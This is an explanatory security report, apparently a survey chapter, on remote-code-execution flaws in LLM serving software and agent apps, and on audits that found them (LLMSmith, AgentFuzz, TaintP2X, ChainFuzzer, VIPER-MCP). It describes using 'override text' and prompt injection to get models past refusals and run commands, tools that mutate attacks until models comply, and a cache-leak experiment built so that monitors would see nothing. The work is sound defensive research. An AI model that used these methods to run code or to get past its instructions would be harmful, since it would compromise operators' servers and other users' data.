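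llama.cpp is a C/C++ program for running models on anything from laptops to servers. It has an optional RPC server, which lets one machine ask another to do part of the computation. ("RPC" stands for remote procedure call.) A request can tell this server to copy one tensor, or block of numbers, onto another. If the destination tensor had no elements, the server skipped its bounds check and copied the data anyway. An attacker could also ask the server where its memory buffers were, then aim the copy at a chosen address.

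Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that llama.cpp's RPC server has no built-in authentication and contains a flaw (CVE-2026-137567) with a severity score of 9.8. The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released the fix, b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, and no exploitation had been reported at that point. This was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks, which suggests that more may follow. People who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started the RPC server are unaffected.

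CVE-2025-62164, a memory error in vLLM, was more exposed because it was in the public API that apps use to request completions. Clients could send prompt embeddings, the vectors for a prompt's tokens, instead of text. These embeddings could be sent as a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. When vLLM expanded the tensor to its full size, an invalid position could make it write outside the tensor's memory. PyTorch had a check for invalid positions, but version 2.8.0 had turned it off by default.

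The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1 fixed it. An attacker could crash the server and possibly run code. The attack came through an interface meant for clients, so isolating the internal sockets would not have stopped it.

### Interfaces that run code on request

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, and operators often use it to coordinate inference servers. Its job submission interface is designed to run users' programs on the cluster, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a memory error to run code. According to CVE-2023-48022, this interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it could submit a job.

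Ray's developers dispute that this is a vulnerability. The CVE record includes their position that nobody should run Ray outside a strictly controlled network. Their objection has some logic, since the feature works as intended, but if an operator exposes the interface by mistake, there is no login to stop an attacker. A later section covers the attacks that followed.

A more recent flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let attackers reach copies of Ray that weren't on the internet at all. A developer running Ray on a laptop might visit a malicious website or see a compromised advertisement. The attack then uses DNS rebinding:

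1. The developer's browser loads a page from the attacker's domain.
2. The attacker changes the domain's address record so that it points to the developer's own machine.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same domain. The browser permits it, because the name hasn't changed, but the request now goes to Ray.
4. Ray runs the job in the request.

Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking whether the User-Agent header, which identifies the client, began with "Mozilla", but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change that header. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.4, that version 2.52.0 fixes it, and that attackers were exploiting it by August 2026. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

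vLLM's own web server also has control endpoints that its API key doesn't protect. The key covers only addresses beginning with `/v1`. Anyone who can connect can use the `/invocations` endpoint to query the model without a key, or `/pause` to stop it, according to vLLM. If the operator has turned on development mode, an endpoint called `/collective_rpc` lets callers invoke arbitrary methods on the engine, which the documentation describes as "extremely dangerous". The key check itself was unreliable for a long time. OSV's *vLLM* (2026) records a flaw that let callers bypass it in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 (CVE-2026-48746), partly because of how Starlette, the library behind BadHost, trusted the web server beneath it.

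### Model files that run code when loaded

Operators often download models from public repositories such as Hugging Face. For years, the standard way to save a PyTorch model was as a pickle file, which can run code when it is loaded. An attacker can therefore run code on a server without reaching it over the network, either by persuading its operator to try a malicious model or by replacing a file the operator already trusts.

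INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68772* (2026) describes a flaw in version 0.94.6 of ZenML, a tool for managing machine-learning work. An attacker who could write to a team's shared file store could replace a saved object with a malicious pickle, and the code would run when any colleague or automated process loaded it. Write access to the store could therefore let an attacker run code on other people's machines.

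vLLM loaded downloaded weights in the same unsafe way until early 2025 (CVE-2025-24357). Its developers first switched to PyTorch's restricted loader, which accepts only tensors and a few simple types. The restricted loader then turned out to have a flaw of its own in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 (CVE-2025-32434), so an attacker could bypass the fix until vLLM 0.8.0 moved to the newer PyTorch.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used the vLLM flaw to test what code inside an inference server could do to other users. They replaced the function that looks up which parts of the KV cache belong to each request with one that always returned the first request's cache. Two simulated users then greeted the model at the same time, introducing themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply addressed to Alice. The leaked data left the GPU only in an ordinary reply, so a monitor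 looking for stolen files or unusual connections would have found nothing.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk from weights. A safetensors file lists each tensor's name, type, size and position, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no way to specify a function for the loader to call. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, also stores weights without pickle.

These formats protect only the weights, but a model repository may also contain Python code that a new type of model needs. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. The code can be malicious even if the weights are in safetensors. In vLLM before 0.11.1, one model type's configuration could make the server fetch and run such code even when the operator had refused permission (CVE-2025-66448).

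Model files can also carry a chat template, which arranges messages into a single prompt. These templates use Jinja2, the engine described earlier. llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, once evaluated templates from GGUF files without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run code (CVE-2024-34359). Even when a format is safe, the program that reads it can have memory errors. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) raises this danger about GGUF, which it calls a complex binary format. No file format can show whether the weights will make the model misbehave.

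### What did fuzzing find?

Researchers found most of the flaws above by reading code. Fuzzing automates the search by sending software huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao et al., May 2026) introduced GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference servers. Unlike ordinary fuzzers, which vary one input at a time, GRIEF varies a whole schedule of requests, because some failures appear only when several users' requests overlap.

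It varies the arrival times of requests, adds cancellations and disconnections, and combines parts of different schedules. It keeps the schedules that put the server under unusual pressure and modifies them further. Each request is valid on its own, and the simulated attacker has only the access of an ordinary client.

Detecting a wrong answer is harder than detecting a crash, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. GRIEF replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token where the new reply differs from the original. It then computes

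Δ = log P(replayed token) − log P(original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. If the original token was among the likeliest choices and Δ is small, the two tokens were nearly tied and GRIEF dismisses the difference. A large gap means that the original token was improbable for that prompt, so something else, such as another user's data, probably influenced the reply.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model. They report 15 vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten and two received CVEs. Their breakdown by type accounts for 13:

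| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or loss of service | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one type of failure, a request could reuse stale cache data from another, so a user might receive a value from a stranger's prompt. In a vLLM slowdown, one kind of request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, then stopped their replies completely.

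These findings show how much can go wrong in this software without any malformed input, and they took only 16 hours of testing to find, but none of them is code execution. GRIEF didn't test for pickle on internal sockets or malicious model files, so its results don't indicate how many RCE flaws remain.

### Is a private network enough?

Maintainers generally answer reports about internal channels by pointing to their documentation. vLLM's documentation describes all traffic between its machines as insecure by default and says operators must put the machines on an isolated network. Faisal notes that llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. On this view, anyone who exposes these channels has made a configuration mistake, and adding authentication would slow down everyone who followed the instructions.

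Researchers reply that many operators don't follow that guidance. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet. It identified them by the greeting that all ZeroMQ software sends, so the total includes programs unrelated to AI. The researchers say some clearly belonged to production inference servers.

*Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives better counts of the web interfaces. It found 71,249 self-hosted deployments on 16 platforms, and 75% of those that responded accepted API requests without authentication. The platforms include both inference servers and workflow builders such as Dify.

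Other totals vary widely. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services across 15 frameworks. For Ollama alone, a popular program for running models locally, LeakIX found about 12,000 open servers in February 2026, while SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted about 175,000 hosts over several months, including many that were online only briefly. An open web interface differs from an open internal socket, and none of these totals measures how many servers an attacker could take over through pickle. LeakIX argues that the totals still matter because anyone on the internet can exploit the next flaw in a server that has no login.

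Network isolation would have blocked most of the socket attacks, as the maintainers say, but it is harder to achieve than their advice implies. PyNcclPipe opened its port to every network even when the operator specified a private one, and LMCache's own example exposed the cache server. The Ray attack reached a private machine through its user's browser.

A private network also contains the organisation's other machines, some of which handle requests from strangers. The spreadsheet app's server must contact the inference server, and a broad network rule may let it reach the internal ports too. An attacker who gets the model to write harmful Python could then use the app server to send a malicious pickle to the inference server, which would treat it as a message from a trusted machine.

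## What did the first audit of frameworks and live apps find?

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far one at a time. In 2023, Liu and colleagues carried out what they believe was the first systematic search for RCE in both LLM frameworks and live apps built on them. Their method, LLMSmith, uses a program to search a framework's source code for paths to dangerous functions and a fixed series of prompts to test apps. They found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks and exploited 17 of 51 apps, 16 of them through RCE.

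The paper first appeared online in September 2023, and the final version came out at CCS, a major computer-security conference, in October 2024. The models and frameworks it covers are now old, but researchers still compare newer tools with it.

### How does the search work?

LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files at the time, but few of them ran text as code. LLMSmith therefore starts from the dangerous functions and works backwards to the functions that app developers call:

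1. It finds every file that mentions a sink. It looks for three sinks: `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`, which starts another program.
2. It builds a call graph for those files, which is a map of which functions call which, and finds the function that calls the sink.
3. It searches the framework for files that mention that function, and finds its caller in the same way.
4. It repeats the third step until it reaches a function that the framework offers to app developers, or runs out of callers.

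The functions along this route form a call chain. The LangChain path described earlier, from `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` to `exec`, is part of one such chain. The search traced it back one step further, to `create_csv_agent`.

Indirect calls, such as the one from LangChain's agent to its Python tool, are harder to trace. For these, LLMSmith looks for the places where the framework creates the tool and continues the search from there. It handled six of the eight indirect calls in the final set of chains. Liu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate of 25%, but the figure covers only these eight calls, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the search missed overall.

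Working backwards is much faster. PyCG, an existing tool for building call graphs, ran on all of LangChain and LlamaIndex for over 24 hours without producing a result. It found 13 chains across the 11 frameworks, while LLMSmith, which uses PyCG on only a few files at a time, found 51 in about 44 seconds. Most chains were short, averaging two to six steps depending on the framework, so these flaws weren't deeply hidden.

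### Why did people have to check each chain?

LLMSmith follows calls but doesn't follow data. Suppose a framework contains these two functions:

```python
def run_answer(reply):
    exec(reply)

def show_version():
    subprocess.run(["python", "--version"])
```

Both call a sink, so LLMSmith would treat them alike. An attacker who controls the model's reply can exploit the first, but the second always runs the same harmless command. A data-flow analysis could distinguish them by tracking whether untrusted data reaches the sink.

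Liu and colleagues left out data-flow analysis because it is complex and slow on such large programs. Their search produced few enough chains to check by hand, so they used each framework's documentation to build an attack for each chain and test whether it worked.

This division of work explains why they report two false-positive rates. The lower rate, 2.0% (one chain in 51), measures mistakes in tracing the calls. For example, LLMSmith can confuse two functions with the same name and report a route that doesn't exist. The higher rate, 13.7% (seven chains in 51), counts every chain that couldn't run arbitrary code. It includes real routes where an attacker couldn't control the sink's input, or where the framework isolated the code, as Auto-GPT did with Docker. The higher rate is more useful to a defender who wants to know how many reported chains were dangerous.

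Neither rate applies to other kinds of software. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a test of LLMSmith on four Python agents. The researchers were looking for flaws that an attacker could exploit through a skill, a package of instructions that a user installs to extend an agent. LLMSmith found 5 of 20 known flaws and missed the rest because its list of sinks was too short. It also raised 328 false alarms, which made up 98.5% of its reports. The researchers estimated the number of false alarms partly from a sample, and a skill could not control what reached the sink in any of the reports they inspected.

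The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMSmith. The 20 known flaws all came from the researchers' own tool, while LLMSmith was designed for frameworks and prompts, with a person checking each result. The LangChain functions in the original audit existed to run generated code, so a path to `exec` was a strong warning sign. An agent may start other programs for many routine reasons, so the same kind of path is a much weaker warning sign there.

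### What did the audit find in the frameworks?

The frameworks ranged from pandas-llm, with 18 GitHub stars, to Auto-GPT, with about 159,000. In the table, "override text" means extra wording that got the model to ignore its template or its safety training.

| Framework | Chains | Flaws | What triggered the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 15 | 5 | Four plain prompts, one loaded file |
| Langflow | 11 | 2 | One web request, one loaded file |
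| PandasAI | 5 | 3 | Prompts with override text |
| MetaGPT | 4 | 2 | Prompts with override text |
| LlamaIndex | 3 | 2 | Prompts with override text |
| Griptape | 3 | 1 | Prompt with override text |
| Lagent | 3 | 1 | Plain prompt |
| pandas-llm | 2 | 2 | One plain prompt, one with override text |
| Langroid | 2 | 1 | Prompt with override text |
| Auto-GPT | 2 | 0 | None |
| Vanna | 1 | 1 | Prompt with override text |

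Of the 51 chains, 44 could run arbitrary code, but Liu and colleagues count only 20 flaws. One reason is that several chains can lead to the same function. They may also have left out cases where the code could run only on a user's own machine, though their 2023 version included local execution in the equivalent count.

Nineteen of the 20 flaws allowed RCE, and the other, in PandasAI, let an attacker read and write files. The researchers had to defeat PandasAI's custom sandbox and a repaired evaluator in LlamaIndex, as described earlier. Attackers could exploit three of the flaws without a prompt, including the 2023 flaw in Langflow's code-validation endpoint.

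Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20 flaws. The work led to 13 new CVEs, six of them with a severity score of 9.8. There are fewer CVEs than flaws partly because related flaws can share one, as those in three LangChain functions did. One of the 20 flaws, in LangChain's code for loading prompts from files, already had a CVE from other researchers.

The developers of eight frameworks replied within a day or two, but fixes often took much longer. LangChain and LlamaIndex began warning users about the functions that run code. App developers must still decide whether to use those functions, which their apps may need to work.

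Readers may still come across older counts from the same project. The October 2023 version reported 13 flaws in six frameworks, and *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) repeats those figures. *LLM4Shell*, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2024, reported 15 flaws in eight frameworks. The results for live apps are the same in all three versions, so the app tests date from 2023.

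### How did the researchers choose 51 apps?

To find apps that were likely to be vulnerable, the researchers searched GitHub for code that used at least one of six functions they had already exploited in LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI. They found 453 repositories. Many repositories belong to apps that are not online, so the researchers looked for web addresses in each project's description and instructions.

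This produced 2,398 addresses, but in a random sample of 100, only four led to an app. After filtering out images, social networks and other unlikely links, the researchers had 157 addresses, of which 65 led to apps. They then removed apps that didn't work, required an invitation or didn't use a vulnerable function.

To find apps without public code, the researchers took keywords from the descriptions of the GitHub projects and searched social networks and two directories of AI apps. They collected 136 candidates but dropped those that required payment, an invitation or a complicated registration, and those whose pages didn't work.

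The final set had 24 apps with public code and 27 without. According to the 2023 version, both groups included apps found through the directories and apps found through GitHub. Liu and colleagues found eight of the apps with public code through the directories and later located their repositories. Eleven of the apps without public code came from links in the GitHub projects, and the researchers couldn't confirm that these sites used a vulnerable function.

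An attacker could choose targets the same way. MITRE's *Call Chains*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who find a vulnerable chain in a framework and then scan for apps that use it.

### How did they test each app?

The researchers put each app through a series of increasingly serious tests:

1. Basic use: can the app answer a simple calculation or print a result?
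2. Real execution: does it run code, or does the model only make up a plausible output?
3. A system command: can a plain request make the server do something harmless, such as list its files?
4. A system command with a bypass: if not, does it work with override text, or with code written to get past a filter?
5. Network access: can the server contact a machine that the researchers control?
6. Lasting control: can the server download and run a program that gives the researchers a remote command line?

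The researchers added the second test after an app's output misled them. When they asked the app for certain lines of a file, it returned believable text, but something looked odd. The developer confirmed that the app couldn't run code and that the model had invented the lines.

A hash makes this kind of invention easy to detect. The SHA-256 function turns any text into 64 characters that look random, and changing one letter changes the result completely. Python can compute the hash in one line, but a model can't realistically guess it. If the researchers choose a random string, its hash is also unlikely to be in the training data or on the web. A correct hash is strong evidence that the app ran code.

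LLMSmith used three such questions: a hash, a decoding task and a long calculation. An app passed if it got at least two right. Some current models might solve the decoding task and the calculation by reasoning alone, so anyone repeating the test today should give the hash more weight.

The process required some manual work. If an app failed either of the first two tests, a person checked whether it needed a different prompt. Liu and colleagues also note that someone has to write a script to interact with each website or do the tests manually. A complete successful attack then took about 97 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for the website.

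### What happened to the 51 apps?

The first four rows of the table list the successful attacks. Each app that gave lasting control also appears in the row for system commands, and each app that gave root access appears in both of those rows. The other five rows list the reasons 34 apps resisted.

| Result | Public code (24 apps) | No public code (27 apps) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
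| System commands (RCE) | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Lasting remote control | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Root access | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| App malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| App couldn't run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| App restricted prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| App kept code off the server | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown reason | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Seven of the 16 apps with RCE ran a system command after a plain request. Another seven needed override text, and two needed code that got past a filter. All 16 could also contact outside machines, so an attacker could make them download further programs. In 14, the researchers obtained a reverse shell, in which the server connects to the attacker's machine and accepts commands from it.

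The researchers gained root access through four apps, and the paper gives two accounts of how. In one, all four apps had programs whose settings wrongly let ordinary users run them as root. In the other, only two apps had this problem, and the remaining two were already running as root. Neither account involves an attack on the operating system's kernel, so more careful configuration would have limited the damage.

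The researchers carried out these attacks on live servers and reported all 17 flaws to the developers. Some developers added protections within two hours, but seven reports had received no reply by the time of the final paper. The researchers used only their own copies of the apps to test attacks that could harm other users, which a later section covers.

Very few of the 34 failed attacks show that an app was well protected. Almost 40% of these apps malfunctioned, and another 29% had no ability to run code. The clearest security success was in the two apps that ran Pyodide in the visitor's browser, where harmful code could reach only the attacker's own machine.

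### Does publishing code make an app easier to attack?

Liu and colleagues exploited 14 of the 24 apps with public code (58.3%), but only 3 of the 27 others (11.1%). They attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the code, see whether a flaw exists and plan a way past any protection.

The way the researchers chose the apps probably explains part of the gap too. They had checked that the apps from GitHub used a vulnerable function, but they chose most of the others by keywords in their descriptions. Nine of the apps without public code did not run code at all, compared with one of the apps with public code.

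A fairer comparison excludes the apps that malfunctioned or couldn't run code. Among the rest, the researchers exploited 14 of 16 apps with public code (88%) and 3 of 12 without (25%). The gap is still large, so access to the code may well have helped. But attacks on five of the 12 closed apps failed for unknown reasons, and 12 apps are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from that of better protection. The result isn't a good argument for keeping code secret, because an attacker can still find a hidden call to `exec` by trial and error.

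### What do the rates mean?

The audit showed that ordinary users of public websites could take over servers by typing prompts, and that the problem wasn't confined to one framework or developer. The researchers selected apps that seemed likely to run generated code, which excluded most chatbots and writing assistants, so the overall vulnerability rate of 33% doesn't apply to LLM-integrated apps in general.

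The 453 repositories can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field either. Liu and colleagues checked 50 of them at random and found that 19 contained apps, only five of which were online. Much of the vulnerable code was in tutorials, experiments and other projects that outsiders couldn't reach.

Only 20 of the 51 apps passed the test for real code execution. If all 16 apps with RCE were among them, as the order of the tests implies, then 80% of the apps that clearly ran code let an attacker run system commands. This is a better measure of the risk of running generated code than the 33% figure, although it comes from only 20 apps.

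The small number of apps also leaves a wide margin of error. Even if the apps had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 22% to 47% for all apps, 39% to 76% for those with public code, and 4% to 28% for the rest. These ranges don't account for how the researchers chose the apps.

The results could also understate the risk. The researchers couldn't properly test the 13 apps that malfunctioned, and a determined attacker might have kept trying where they stopped. They also tested only what a visitor could type, so an app that resisted might still have been open to a planted document or a flaw in its web software. But the results could overstate the risk too, because the researchers excluded paid services, which may have had larger security budgets, and they describe some of the apps they tested as experimental.

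*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports that 31 of 36 real apps (86%) were susceptible to prompt injection, but it uses a looser definition of success. It counts outcomes such as misusing the app's model or revealing its hidden prompt, which don't require code execution. The two rates therefore don't show which group of apps was safer.

LLMSmith covers only Python, so the audit did not examine frameworks in languages such as TypeScript or Rust. The tool is a prototype, according to its code repository.

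The rates may not apply today, mainly because the models are old. The same prompts might now fail against many of these apps, since two recent models resisted every attempt in the TicketOracle tests. But other models still complied with several of those attacks, so the result would depend on which model each app now uses.

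## What have later audits found?

LLMSmith's users still had to check whether an attacker could control the data reaching each dangerous function, and to write a prompt that proved it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published five audits that automated one or both of these steps. Together the audits report several hundred flaws, but their totals can't simply be added or ranked because they count flaws so differently.

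### Fuzzing with sentences

AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, finds flaws by fuzzing, and uses GPT-4o to write and revise its test requests in plain English. Ordinary fuzzers change their inputs at random, which rarely works on an agent because a scrambled sentence won't make the model call a particular tool.

Like LLMSmith, AgentFuzz finds each sink and traces the calls backwards from it, but the trace doesn't have to reach the user's input. It mainly needs the names of the functions and classes near the sink, because developers usually name a tool after what it does. For example, if `calculator` calls `eval`, the model can infer that the tool does arithmetic and write a request to calculate 3 * (4 + 5).

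AgentFuzz sends the request to a running copy of the agent and records which functions run. It then computes a score:

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S, the semantic score, is a model's rating from 0 to 10 of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the vulnerable tool. D, the distance score, is 1/x, where x is the number of steps to the sink from the nearest function that ran. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has selected the request and 0.1 for each time it has selected the same call chain, which keeps it from trying the same approach indefinitely. AgentFuzz revises the request with the highest score.

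The meaning score helps because the distance is often unknown. The document-search agent described earlier looked up its tools by name at run time, so a map of its code shows no route to the vulnerable permission-check tool. D is therefore 0 both for a request that starts a web search and for one that starts an ordinary Elasticsearch search. The Elasticsearch request is closer in meaning to the vulnerable tool, so the model might rate it 8 and the web search 2. Their scores would then be 4 and 1, and AgentFuzz would continue with the Elasticsearch request.

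Even one step from the sink, D adds only half a point, while S can add five. When the researchers removed S, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34, barely more than the 26 it found by choosing requests at random.

If a request leads the agent to choose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz has a model rewrite the task. If the right tool ran but a condition in its code blocked the path to the sink, a constraint solver works out which argument would satisfy the condition, and AgentFuzz replaces the words in the request that produced the original argument. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test, such as code that prints the number 1, and checks whether the sink receives it.

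The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents that offer web services and have more than 1,000 GitHub stars each. It spent up to five minutes on each of 828 calls to sinks and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, including seven in Bisheng. The paper reports 23 CVEs in its abstract and main table but 27 in another passage.

A model might pass along a harmless test but refuse a real attack, so the researchers replaced the tests with attack code by hand. All 34 flaws were exploitable. Fourteen attacks needed text to overcome the model's refusal or its instructions, and five needed a way around restrictions on the code. The researchers noticed that developers often relied on the model to block attacks that ordinary code could have stopped. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, used a prompt to instruct its planner to reject risky requests.

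A manual review of the code around 83 calls that AgentFuzz had classified as safe found one real flaw. It was in an agent called Devika, which stored an attacker's text from one message and ran it after the next. In 78 of the other calls, a user couldn't control the input, and in the remaining four, strict checks protected the call. One miss in 83 suggests about ten across all the calls that AgentFuzz classified as safe, but a sample this small is also consistent with anything from one to about 50.

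### Treating the model's reply as untrusted

Fuzzing requires a working copy of every app, so it is hard to apply to thousands of projects. *TaintP2X* instead analysed source code without running it. He, Wang and colleagues presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026.

A conventional taint analysis starts from what a user types and loses the trail when the text enters the model. TaintP2X starts on the other side and treats the model's reply as the source. Consider this simplified program:

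```python
def ask(text):
    return client.generate(text)

command = ask(form["request"])
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

TaintP2X lists 97 functions that call models, taken from providers' libraries and from frameworks such as LangChain. Suppose the list includes `client.generate` but not the developer's own function, `ask`. TaintP2X uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to check the code around the `client.generate` call and determine whether `ask` also returns a model's reply. If it does, TaintP2X marks `command` as tainted and follows it to `subprocess.run`, one of 236 sinks it recognises.

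DeepSeek-V3 then checks whether the result is a false positive. If the program always sends the same prompt, an attacker can't influence the reply, so the result isn't a vulnerability. The model also assesses whether any checks between the reply and the sink would stop an attack.

This filtering removed 132 of TaintP2X's 168 false alarms but also 17 of its 95 real cases, raising the share of real cases among its reports from 36% to 68%. Some of the remaining false alarms came from ordinary functions that looked like model calls, and others from checks that take effect only when the program runs.

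The researchers collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model call and a sensitive function, then kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Of these paths, 74 involved code or command injection, 15 file access, nine server-side request forgery, two email and one SQL injection. The paper doesn't explain how the reported paths relate to the 78 real cases.

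AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI, runs Python written by a model. It had a blocklist, but He and colleagues got the model to create a file using a function the list didn't include. Another flaw was in the coding agent gpt-engineer, which checked that a file path began with its working folder before resolving references to parent folders, so the model could supply a path that passed the check but led outside that folder.

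Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 8,119 pairs of inserted text and model output in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* and found that the text visibly influenced the output in 93% of them. When models were given information about this influence, their F1 score for detecting whether inserted text could reach a sink rose from at most 63% to between 79% and 82%. The F1 score accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms.

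### Why did developers confirm only seven?

He and colleagues reported 40 of the 101 paths to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. The researchers held back most of the others because the project had already published a warning, the path gave access only to unimportant files, or the code was a test or demonstration.

The other 94 were not necessarily false alarms. Developers never had a chance to judge 61 of them, and He and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining 33 were rejected and how many went unanswered. A developer might also agree that a path exists but regard running generated code as the purpose of the program.

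Developers' responses may also depend on the evidence in each report, since a busy maintainer may ignore one that requires more investigation. In the LLMSmith audit, developers confirmed 17 of 20 framework flaws, but the researchers had already built a working attack for each one. He et al. chose high-confidence paths and relied partly on developers' replies to establish whether those paths were exploitable.

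If the 68% accuracy applied to the 40 reports, about 27 would describe real paths, nearly four times the seven that developers confirmed. Even a real path might have little practical effect, as the reasons for not reporting the others show. The 101 paths are therefore best treated as places for a developer to check, and the seven confirmed reports as a minimum count of vulnerabilities.

The audit also suggests that dangerous connections between model calls and sensitive functions are uncommon. All the repositories contained both, but TaintP2X reported a path between them in only 1.6%. The true share could be higher, because TaintP2X covers only Python and can miss paths that depend on how a program behaves at run time.

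### Combinations of tools

AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. ChainFuzzer, which Wu, Nan and colleagues introduced in March 2026, looks for combinations like the one described earlier, where one tool saves a file and another runs it.

ChainFuzzer first finds tools whose inputs can reach a sink, then works backwards to tools that could supply those inputs. It connects two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool accepts one. It also connects them if one writes to a file or database that the other reads. These rules produce many chains that an agent would be unlikely to use for a real task, so a model discards them.

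ChainFuzzer must then get the agent to follow the chain. It writes a request, runs it and compares the agent's tool calls with the intended sequence. If the agent skips a step or uses the wrong file, a model revises that part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request only after it works five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, revising the requests raised the share of runs in which the agent followed the chain from 27% to 95%.

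Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts an attack into the user's message or into material that a tool reads, such as a web page. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the attack and tries again. In a test on 100 flaws it had already confirmed, unchanged attacks succeeded 18% of the time and altered ones 89%. These rates don't apply to agents in general, because the researchers chose only flaws they knew how to exploit.

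Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular apps and frameworks with 998 tools and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. Command or code injection accounted for 200 of the 365. In 65 of those, the attack came from outside material rather than the user's message, so an attacker might not need access to the app.

ChainFuzzer's total of 365 vulnerabilities is about ten times AgentFuzz's, even though 13 of its 20 apps were also in the AgentFuzz sample. Part of the difference is probably because ChainFuzzer counts chains. It identified only 199 tools with a reachable sink, so many of the vulnerabilities must end in the same tool as another. Fixing one such tool could remove several vulnerabilities.

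The standard of proof was also lower for command injection. ChainFuzzer counted a success if the attacker's text reached a function that runs commands, whether or not the command had an effect. The sample included OpenClaw, a personal assistant that is supposed to run commands, and Wu and colleagues don't mention excluding tools made for that purpose. They report no CVEs or confirmations from developers. The audit is good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses many routes, but weaker evidence of how many separate mistakes developers need to fix.

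### Nearly 40,000 MCP servers

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) uses a stricter definition. It excludes tools meant to run commands and looks for ones that do so by mistake. It also covers server-side request forgery and path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to leave the permitted folder.

VIPER-MCP begins with a taint analysis of the server's code. An ordinary alert may identify only a file and line, which isn't enough to choose a request for fuzzing, so VIPER-MCP runs a second set of queries to find which tool contains the flaw. It then generates four versions of a request, presenting the task as, for example, a routine workflow or a diagnosis of a problem. It sends them to an agent connected to the server and monitors the sink.

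If the agent chooses the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP changes how the request presents the task. If the agent chooses the right tool but the attack doesn't reach the sink, VIPER-MCP changes only the argument. Making these changes separately keeps a fix to one part from breaking the other.

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source repositories and found 106 new vulnerabilities, which had received 67 CVEs by the time of the paper. For each one, they observed an agent calling the vulnerable tool and the attack having a real effect. One was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer and has about 11,000 GitHub stars. Its tool for writing files inserted the requested file path into a command that ran as root, so an attacker could use a crafted path to add a second command and take full control of the container.

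The model sometimes blocked an attack by accident. In context-sync, a server with a tool for Git version control, the attack depended on unusual punctuation in a file path. The agent kept removing or neutralising the punctuation, apparently because the path looked malformed. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to produce a request that led the agent to pass the path along unchanged, so that the attacker's command ran. A developer who tried the attack once could have concluded that the server was safe, although its code contained no protection.

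The choice of model also affected how many flaws VIPER-MCP could confirm. In one test on 130 vulnerable servers, it triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of them when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and judged the requests, depending on which model ran the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and judging the requests, it triggered flaws in at most two, because Haiku refused to write the attacks.

Sun and colleagues found about one vulnerability for every 376 repositories. This isn't a reliable overall rate, because some servers couldn't run without outside services and the scanner doesn't cover every type of flaw. In particular, it doesn't check for code injection, so it would miss a tool that passes a model's argument to `eval`.

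### Agents that install skills

In September 2026, *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* introduced TrustProbe, which tests agents that load skills. The attacker is a skill's author, and the attack only requires the user to install the skill and ask the agent to use it.

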